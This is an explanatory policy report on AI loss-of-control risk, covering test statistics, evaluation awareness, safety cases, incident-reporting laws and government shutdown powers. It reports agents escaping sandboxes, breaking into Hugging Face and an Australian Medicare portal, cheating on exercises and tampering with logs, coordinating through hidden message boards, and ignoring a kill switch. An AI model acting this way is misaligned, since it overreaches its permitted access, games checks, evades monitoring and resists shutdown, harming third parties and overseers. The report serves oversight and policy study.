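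### Joint tests by the institutes

AI institutes can check one another's methods by running the same tests. Their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a joint exercise on agents in 2025. The exercise covered risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to AISI, and was meant to improve the methods for testing agents. It is therefore better evidence that the institutes can work together than that the agents would accept a shutdown.

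The network has since concentrated on agreeing how to test. It published points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, before the AI summit in India, and outlined further best practice after meeting in Seoul that summer. Shared methods matter because two institutes that allow an agent different amounts of computing power can report different abilities for the same model.

British and American testers have also jointly examined individual models, including OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. In July 2026, they assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. A month later, it escaped from AISI's sandbox, which shows that a model can be less capable at hacking than its competitors and still get out of a test environment.

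### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose the company in Lyon gives Heron 300 tasks in which it could copy itself without permission, and it never does. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

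The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent. At that rate, Heron would fail about 10,000 times if customers gave it a million similar tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million tasks, the company would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

The same calculation applies to the five models that took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's evaluation. Even if all five behaved identically, 44 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of about 6.6 percent on their failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one run out of 35, or about 2.9 percent, so the evaluation does not show that the other five were safer than Sol.

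AISI's runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. If one failure makes others more likely, 300 runs may provide much less information than the 300 independent runs the formula requires. The company in Lyon also has to assume that its monitors detected every failure and that its test tasks resemble what customers will ask Heron to do.

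OpenAI's simulation addresses the last problem by using tasks from the company's real work, and is large enough to measure a rare behaviour. Astra's 34 warnings in 54,218 tasks equal about 630 per million, compared with about 1,350 per million for Sol. But a large number of realistic tasks does not help if the model can still distinguish the test from real use.

### When the model recognises the test

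Suppose Heron recognises 270 of its 300 runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those runs for that reason. Only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it will treat customers. With no failures in 30 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 9.5 percent, or 95,000 failures in a million tasks. If Heron recognises all 300 runs as tests, the calculation gives no upper bound on its failure rate outside tests.

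More runs of the same kind don't solve this. The company also can't solve it by discarding the 270 runs, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models recognised tests more easily when the transcripts showed agents at work, the setting that matters most for loss of control.

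More recent evidence suggests that agents can learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what the company's alignment results for GPT-6 Astra can show.

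*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI treats some of Astra's better behaviour as good news when it may be a warning sign. The same improvement could appear if a model became safer or if it only became better at recognising tests. OpenAI's results do not show that test recognition caused the improvement, but fewer warnings cannot rule it out.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four Anthropic incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks a company it believes is fictional would not necessarily attack a real one. AISI still cannot say when its agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Since tests can overstate or understate the risk, a company cannot correct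 for the error just by adding a safety margin.

Evidence from ordinary use is less affected by this problem. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude, such as working around restrictions to reach data. According to Eurasia Review, several happened during regular work and had minimal real-world impact.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Most company policies use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. These thresholds work much like the tiers the company in Lyon set for Heron. The policies reviewed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are not good enough.

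OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company investigated what Astra could do and concluded that the model had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The threshold was based only on Astra's abilities, but once the model crossed it, OpenAI's policy required safeguards against both misuse by malicious users and loss of control, in the form of unauthorised actions by the model itself.

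Thresholds are fairly easy to check if companies state them precisely, but many do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent, three times the median score.

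AISI defines a safety case as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular context of training or use. The company starts with the conclusion it wants to defend. For Heron, the conclusion might be that during its first six months on the market, it will not run anywhere the company cannot shut it down. The company then has to set out every claim the conclusion depends on, with the evidence for each.

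The simplest such argument is that the model lacks the necessary abilities. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* reports that METR relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR considered this far below what a model would need to automate AI research or replicate by itself. The argument becomes harder to make as models improve. By May 2026, METR regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks, so a developer could no longer use them to show that a very capable model lacked the necessary abilities.

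Heron's developer cannot use this argument, because the model gets past the company's defences in 30 percent of its attempts. Its safety case might instead claim that Heron rarely tries to copy itself, that the monitors detect an attempt within one minute, and that staff can stop it before the copy is complete. Listing these claims separately shows a regulator what to check. The claim about the monitors needs an adversarial test, and the claim about staff needs a surprise exercise at night. The claim that Heron rarely tries is the weakest, because it rests on 300 runs that the model may have recognised as tests.

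One weakness of safety cases is that the company writes the argument and may base it on an assumption that is no longer true. AISI made this mistake with internet access, whose risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A safety case should therefore state what would invalidate it, as the EU's code already requires of a company's Model Report.

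Engineers in other industries also ask whether one failure is enough to cause disaster. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. In AISI's most serious case, a human maintainer rejected the agent's code, which kept it out of the public project. A safety case that depended on one person's attention would not meet the single-failure goal.

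Some evidence appears only once people use a model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before giving its own staff wider access to the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank still considers tests before release necessary, but wants developers to rely more on staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For Heron, this would mean that the company's permission to keep selling the model would expire unless records from real use continued to support the safety case.

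## Which incidents must be reported and who can order a shutdown

When safeguards fail, a government can intervene only if it learns of the failure in time and has the legal power to stop the model. Rules on reporting and shutdown differ widely between jurisdictions. For example, a developer may have to report an incident within five days in the EU but not at all in the UK. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for comparing these rules because OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of it.

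### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to May, when the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 12 May, one of them left a note for the others in an internal store of software packages, and two weeks later an agent used the same store to reach the internet. An internal team saw agents leaving notes and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the later security incident did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

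On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again. Many were stuck on exercises that required them to break into practice software. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. The agents started looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

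*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their answers, and tried to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to pass.

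Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day, OpenAI linked this activity to the intrusion and notified Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July in a statement it has since updated (OpenAI, 2026).

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore leaves out the weeks in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

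### Is the attack reportable?

The attack fits the EU code's definition of loss of control, because for more than a week people could not reliably direct the agents. But the duty to report depends on the harm. The AI Act, which is binding, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and this may not qualify as a serious incident.

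The voluntary code is clearer. A company that has signed it must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time after learning that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and models that copy out their own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

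The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI has signed the code, so it had until 25 July to report the incident. It informed the Commission before its public statement of 21 July. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that a similar attack was not a serious incident under the Act.

California's SB 53, which is also binding, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

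- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The last item is the only one that could cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this item, describing the law as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. The item excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing whether agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs look like deception,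 though OpenAI could reply that most of the agents only exploited technical flaws. The developer makes the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

The two hypothetical cases show gaps in California's reporting rules. The San Diego model that copied itself to an outside server hurt nobody, so its developer must report the escape only if the model used deception and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident in which an agent spoiled $900 million of food and medicines is probably not reportable, because the agent locked out its user's staff rather than deceiving its developer, and the loss was below $1 billion. Under the EU code, a signatory would have five days to report the copied model and 15 days to report the spoiled stock.

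According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the reporting duty applies to any developer of frontier models, so even a start-up too small to need a published safety framework must report. Under the enacted law, developers usually have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The Governor of California (2025) pointed out when signing the law that members of the public can also report incidents. Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion this way on 16 July, but it could not have explained what OpenAI's agents were doing inside their test environment.

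China's framework 3.0 describes almost exactly this kind of case, but both it and TC260's guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services are voluntary. Since November 2025, a more general, binding rule has required companies that run computer networks in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents, most of them within four hours. The rule covers technical faults as well as attacks, so it could apply even if no one had directed the agents. If the case had happened in China, a platform in Hugging Face's position would probably have had to report it within hours, while the developer's duty would have depended on the damage to its own network.

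The table applies each set of rules to the attack as if the developer had been subject to them.

| Rules and status | Is it loss of control? | Do they cover an internal model? | Whom must the developer tell, and how fast? | Who can order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act (binding) and code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, under the code | Disputed under the Act; yes under the code | The AI Office, within five days under the code | The Commission, for models on the market |
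| California: SB 53 (binding) | The agents evaded their developer, but the law does not define the term | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, if the deception item applies | No state official has an emergency power |
| New York: RAISE Act (binding from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Yes | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours, if the incident qualifies | No state official has an emergency power |
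| China: framework 3.0 (voluntary) and cybersecurity rules (binding) | Yes, under the framework | Only in part; the binding rules on generative AI cover services to the public | The cyberspace authorities, usually within four hours, if the developer's own network suffers serious harm | Regulators can suspend a public service |
| Britain: no statute on frontier models | No legal definition | No | Nobody, under any rule specific to AI | No minister or regulator |

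The European Commission has the clearest power to stop a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But OpenAI used the main model in the attack only internally, and a company cannot withdraw a model from the market if it never sold it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not reserve for internal research, played a smaller part. If it was on sale in Europe at the time, the Commission would have a stronger case for acting on that part of the incident.

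### When the deadline starts

Most of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or its model's part in it. For OpenAI, this was 20 July, nine days after the break-in. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. Either report would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already found the intrusion.

If the team that saw disallowed internet access in late May had reported it within 15 days, California would have received the report by 15 June at the latest, 26 days before the break-in. But SB 53 probably did not require a report, because the agents had not yet caused an injury or a catastrophe. Changing what counts as an incident would therefore have made more difference than shortening the deadline.

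But if the definition is too wide, the office could receive more reports than its staff can read. In OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra raised about 630 serious warnings per million tasks. A company that ran a million such tasks a day and had to report every warning would send about 630 reports a day. A better rule might require a report when an agent gets onto the internet, obtains administrator rights or enters another organisation's system without permission. This rule would have covered the access in late May, but not an agent that tried to get access, was blocked and gave up.

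It makes sense to separate a quick first report from a full explanation, because a company may know within a day which systems its agents entered but need months to find out why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

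### What Australia learned, and when

In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified Australia in September, at least 63 days after the access. If the portal kept its access logs for only 60 days, the best record of what the agents had done would have been deleted before Australian officials knew to look for it.

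None of the frontier AI rules in the table required OpenAI to notify Australia. Under the EU's code, reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in Europe. California can share the reports it receives with the federal government and other state agencies, but its law does not mention foreign governments. Those reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so an Australian official could not use that law to obtain one.

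Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal data to report serious breaches. That works if the organisation notices the breach, but in this case the developer had the information, while the duty to report would have fallen on the Australian side. Hugging Face detected its own intruders, but a government department that fails to do so depends on a company across the Pacific to notice them and choose to report them.

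Australia could fix part of this even without an AI developer based there. It could require any company whose AI agents enter an Australian computer system without permission to tell the system's owner within, say, 48 hours of finding out. The rule would be hard to enforce against a company with no Australian business, but OpenAI sells its products there and would have sales at risk. The rule would not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI did not know about the access, but it would have given Medicare an earlier start in August or September.

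### A shutdown under export law

The United States has no law that lets officials shut down a dangerous AI model, but federal export restrictions have already forced a company to suspend two. Anthropic halted access to the models on 12 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

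Export controls are an awkward tool for preventing loss of control. Governments designed them to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so they don't depend on whether a developer can still stop its model. A government could use them against a company that controls its models but is out of favor with the president, and might not think to use them against an internal model with no foreign customers. The Trump administration had also barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Companies will want limits on any new shutdown power to protect them from actions like these.

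A lawsuit offers more protection to the company but is usually slower. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The suit came four months after the July attack on Hugging Face, too late to stop it, but a court can still award compensation or order changes.

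### California's proposed emergency power

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. In September 2026, he asked state agencies how to introduce one and how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as quoted by CalMatters. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, makes non-binding recommendations. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

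The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. This would fill a gap in SB 53, under which each developer writes the framework it must follow. Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

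The report would leave the first response to the developer. According to CalMatters, the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, describes the trigger as evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

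The choice of measure matters in a case like OpenAI's because officials could have acted without making the company switch off ChatGPT, on which millions of people and businesses rely. They could have ordered it to stop one set of cybersecurity tests, disconnect the software store from the internet and isolate the research model's weights. OpenAI isolated the weights itself.

California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives a limit of 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. It also reports that companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, and that independent experts would regularly test these plans. The experts would check, among other things, that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

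Cloud providers matter because an agent may have compromised the developer's own controls. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the research cluster that supported its virtual machines. A shutdown command may not work if it is sent through software that the agents can change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", got past several other safeguards and stopped only when people intervened manually. If a cloud provider can cut power or network access from outside, officials have another way to enforce a shutdown order.

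The testers' independence is a weaker point. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report recommends licensing auditors and suggests that the state consider assigning them to companies. Assigning them is a good idea because an auditor whose findings could lead the state to shut down a client's biggest product would otherwise depend on that client for its next contract.

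Another proposal would let the state limit how much companies use AI to design more powerful AI, and require them to disclose the computing power they use to automate this work. Such a limit could apply before anything has gone wrong, unlike an emergency shutdown, but it is harder to define. A company whose engineers approve every line of AI-written code may be automating less than one whose AI plans a few experiments by itself, even if the first uses far more computing power.

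The legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

### A judge before the order

Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would require a court's permission to suspend a model, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

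The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed SB 53's thresholds (50 people or $1 billion), and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. In the draft, however, the thresholds determine whether the government can stop a model. If the cold-store agent threatened another $900 million of food and medicines but no lives, the government could not use this power to suspend it.

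The draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would override some state laws, including California's. The company that wrote the draft would be subject to it and had recently lost access to two of its own models for 19 days, which is a reason to read it sceptically. But the need for a judge also benefits the public, because it makes it harder for a president to shut down a company for political reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives.

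The News International reports that the FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Congress is working on a proposal to require kill switches on the most powerful models, according to Tom's Hardware. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed prison terms of 20 years for developing superintelligent AI. None of these proposals is law. British MPs have also called for a regulator that can stop dangerous models.

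Requiring a judge to order a shutdown need not cause much delay, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. The evaluators' timetable is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers at Hugging Face about a day after their first break-in there. An evaluator who noticed the attack on the first day might need several more days to complete an assessment, and could then wait another three days before reporting it. The bill would work better if evaluators had to report an imminent danger as soon as they had good reason to suspect one.

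### What evidence would justify an order?

Both California's power and the Anthropic-backed bill would have been hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. Before 19 July, OpenAI didn't understand what was happening, so no official could have had the evidence for an order. Once OpenAI understood, it began stopping the test runs voluntarily, so California's condition that the company refuse to act was never met.

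The better opportunity was between 5 and 8 July. OpenAI had opened a security incident, knew that agents had caused an outage, and was about to resume testing. An inspector who asked to see the May observations could have connected them with the outage and told the company to wait until it had closed every route to the internet. A temporary ban on restarting interferes less with a company than shutting down a running product, and it needs less evidence because the company has already stopped.

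Some evidence that people are losing control of a running model is fairly easy to check. Agents may ignore a stop command, or staff may lose track of how many copies are running or find credentials that no employee created. The reported case of an agent ignoring its kill switch would be strong evidence, and California's wording about a serious risk of losing human control could cover it. Under the Anthropic-backed bill, a catastrophe would also have to be foreseeable, which would depend on what else the agent could do.

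How strong the evidence should be depends on how much a halt costs and how long it lasts. Suppose shutting down a model costs its users and developer $50 million a day, while an uncontrolled attack would cause $5 billion of damage. If a halt would certainly prevent the attack, it is worth its cost when:

probability of the attack > cost of the halt ÷ damage prevented

For a one-day halt, this is $50 million ÷ $5 billion, or 1 percent. For a 19-day halt, as long as Anthropic's in June, it is $950 million ÷ $5 billion, or 19 percent. If the halt had only a 50 percent chance of preventing the attack, both figures would double.

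The calculation supports a low standard of proof for the first day of a halt and a much higher one for a halt that lasts weeks, although the numbers are invented and the harm from a real halt might rise sharply once hospitals or banks ran out of alternatives. California's plan, which allows an immediate order and a court challenge afterwards, could work this way if judges demanded stronger evidence as the days passed. A law that required proof of an imminent catastrophe before the first day would forbid many short halts that are worth making.

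Officials could abuse even an inexpensive halt by issuing a new one-day order every morning, or by using the power to pressure a company in an unrelated dispute. A law could prevent this by limiting how often they can renew an order without a judge's approval and requiring them to publish their reasons once the danger has passed.

### When the developer cannot stop every copy

Switching off a model does not undo what its agents have already done elsewhere. During the July attack, one agent took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and set up a base there for later attacks. Agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, code and cloud services. Stopping the model would not have cancelled those credentials or removed any programs the agents had left behind. An emergency order should therefore require the developer to hand over a list of every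 system its agents entered and every credential they obtained, so that the owners can block further access.

If a model has copied its weights to an unknown server, a country's officials can ask cloud companies to look for the copy, but the search will cover only companies that are subject to that country's law and cooperate. Al Bayan writes that, according to California's own report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

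Open-weight models raise this problem from the day of release. Suppose a company in Beijing publishes a model, 40,000 people download it, and testers discover a week later that it attacks other systems without being told to. A shutdown order from California would have no effect on most of those copies. Even the Chinese government could only have the official download page removed and forbid further use in China. The existing files would remain on thousands of private computers.

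A government could still reduce the danger by ordering cloud companies not to run the model. The largest models need several expensive chips to run well, and many users rent these from cloud companies, so an order would make it harder for an attacker to operate thousands of copies at once. But an attacker with his own servers could continue, and a ban on one set of files would do little against a slightly altered and renamed version.

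An emergency order about these copies may be more useful if it is addressed to the organisations the model could attack. Software companies could fix the flaw it exploits, and hospitals could disconnect exposed systems until they had installed the fix. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so officials may need to warn potential targets even when no developer can carry out a shutdown order.

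## Whether shared concern can support international coordination

A government cannot easily stop a model that runs on another country's servers, so it has a reason to want the other government's help. The argument that countries can coordinate against loss of control has four premises:

1. The main powers describe the same danger.
2. Each would suffer from a failure in another's territory.
3. Some measures help everyone without costing any country its lead in AI.
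4. Governments can check one another's compliance well enough.

Two governments can agree on definitions without inspections, but neither is likely to limit its own companies' training runs unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

### What China and the United States have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the talks led to an agreement later that year to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but that the governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. A participant from the Biden administration told ChinaTalk that Beijing first gave the idea of talks a "cold shoulder", partly because of American export controls, and that the Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety altogether.

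In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but a Chinese-language essay published on 3 September by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, still described them as upcoming. Officials discussed AI on 20 September during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

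Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House did not specify who would operate the channel or which incidents would justify using it, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). These details were still open on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

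On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the meeting also included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

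The Shenzhen agreement concerns what governments deliberately delegate to machines and does not cover an agent that escapes from a company's test environment. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Do the main powers describe the same danger?

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 alongside the United States, the EU and 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act repeats word for word the declaration's warning about issues of control. TC260's newest framework and the EU's code describe many of the same behaviours, such as deceiving testers and acquiring resources without permission. This supports Brian Tse's view that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

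Different priorities can still prevent an agreement. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written for the Asia Society, an American policy and cultural organisation, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin found that Chinese regulators were concerned mainly with information security and political content. Loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in Beijing, but thinks proposals to stop people from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks may do better.

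Graylin's contacts included people close to the regulators, so the finding is useful evidence of what Beijing might accept. But the conference opened four days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In September, TC260 included a very similar case in its framework, and Bessent said, according to Arab48, that his talks with Chinese officials had covered uncontrolled agents as well as cyberattacks by non-state groups. The finding may therefore be out of date for regulators, but it is more likely to hold for developers, who generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules.

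Washington has also found misuse easier to discuss. In May, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by describing events instead of causes. If an AI agent locks a hospital out of its computers, the hospital needs the same help whether a criminal sent the agent or the agent acted without instructions. An agreement on serious attacks by AI agents would cover both cases, but not an escape that has not yet hurt anyone.

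Trump and Xi disagree more about what to do than about whether a danger exists. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi then called for keeping AI development "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

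### Harm that crosses borders

A failure in one country can affect another. In September, Australia learned that an American company's agents had entered its public health insurance portal. But when Chinese and American officials complain about each other's models, they are mostly worried about deliberate attacks. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them. Such fears may lead a government to arm itself against a rival rather than cooperate with it.

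Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, makes a better argument for cooperation, warning that one country may mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and broke into the control system of a port in Texas, American officials would see an intrusion from Chinese servers. They would be unable to tell in the first few hours whether Beijing had ordered it. If they retaliated, both countries might suffer much more damage than the agent caused.

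A country can know all this and still prefer to let others pay for prevention. Suppose each of two countries could spend $10 billion on a safeguard that would prevent $12 billion of expected damage from its own models, half of it at home and half in the other country. The table shows the first country's net gain.

| | Second country adopts the safeguard | Second country does not |
|---|---|---|
| First country adopts it | $2 billion | −$4 billion |
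| First country does not | $6 billion | 0 |

Suppose two countries can each spend $10 billion on a safeguard that prevents $12 billion in damage, half of it at home and half in the other country. Each is $4 billion better off without the safeguard, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it, although each would gain $2 billion if both did. An agreement could solve this, provided that each can see whether the other has kept it. If $11 billion of the damage fell at home, each country would adopt the safeguard without an agreement. Coordination therefore matters most for failures that do much of their damage abroad.

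### Safety without giving up a lead

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is good evidence that competitors can share some safety work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The paper describes research on managing AI's risks as "often an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. The contributors took part as individuals, so their employers have not promised anything. Kelly argues in *Ahead of Beijing* that making common cause with China on such risks is "not a concession", and that if Americans stay away, others will write the frameworks.

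However, some safety knowledge also makes models more capable. An institute needs difficult hacking tasks to test whether a model can break out of a sandbox, and a developer could use the same tasks to train a model to hack better.

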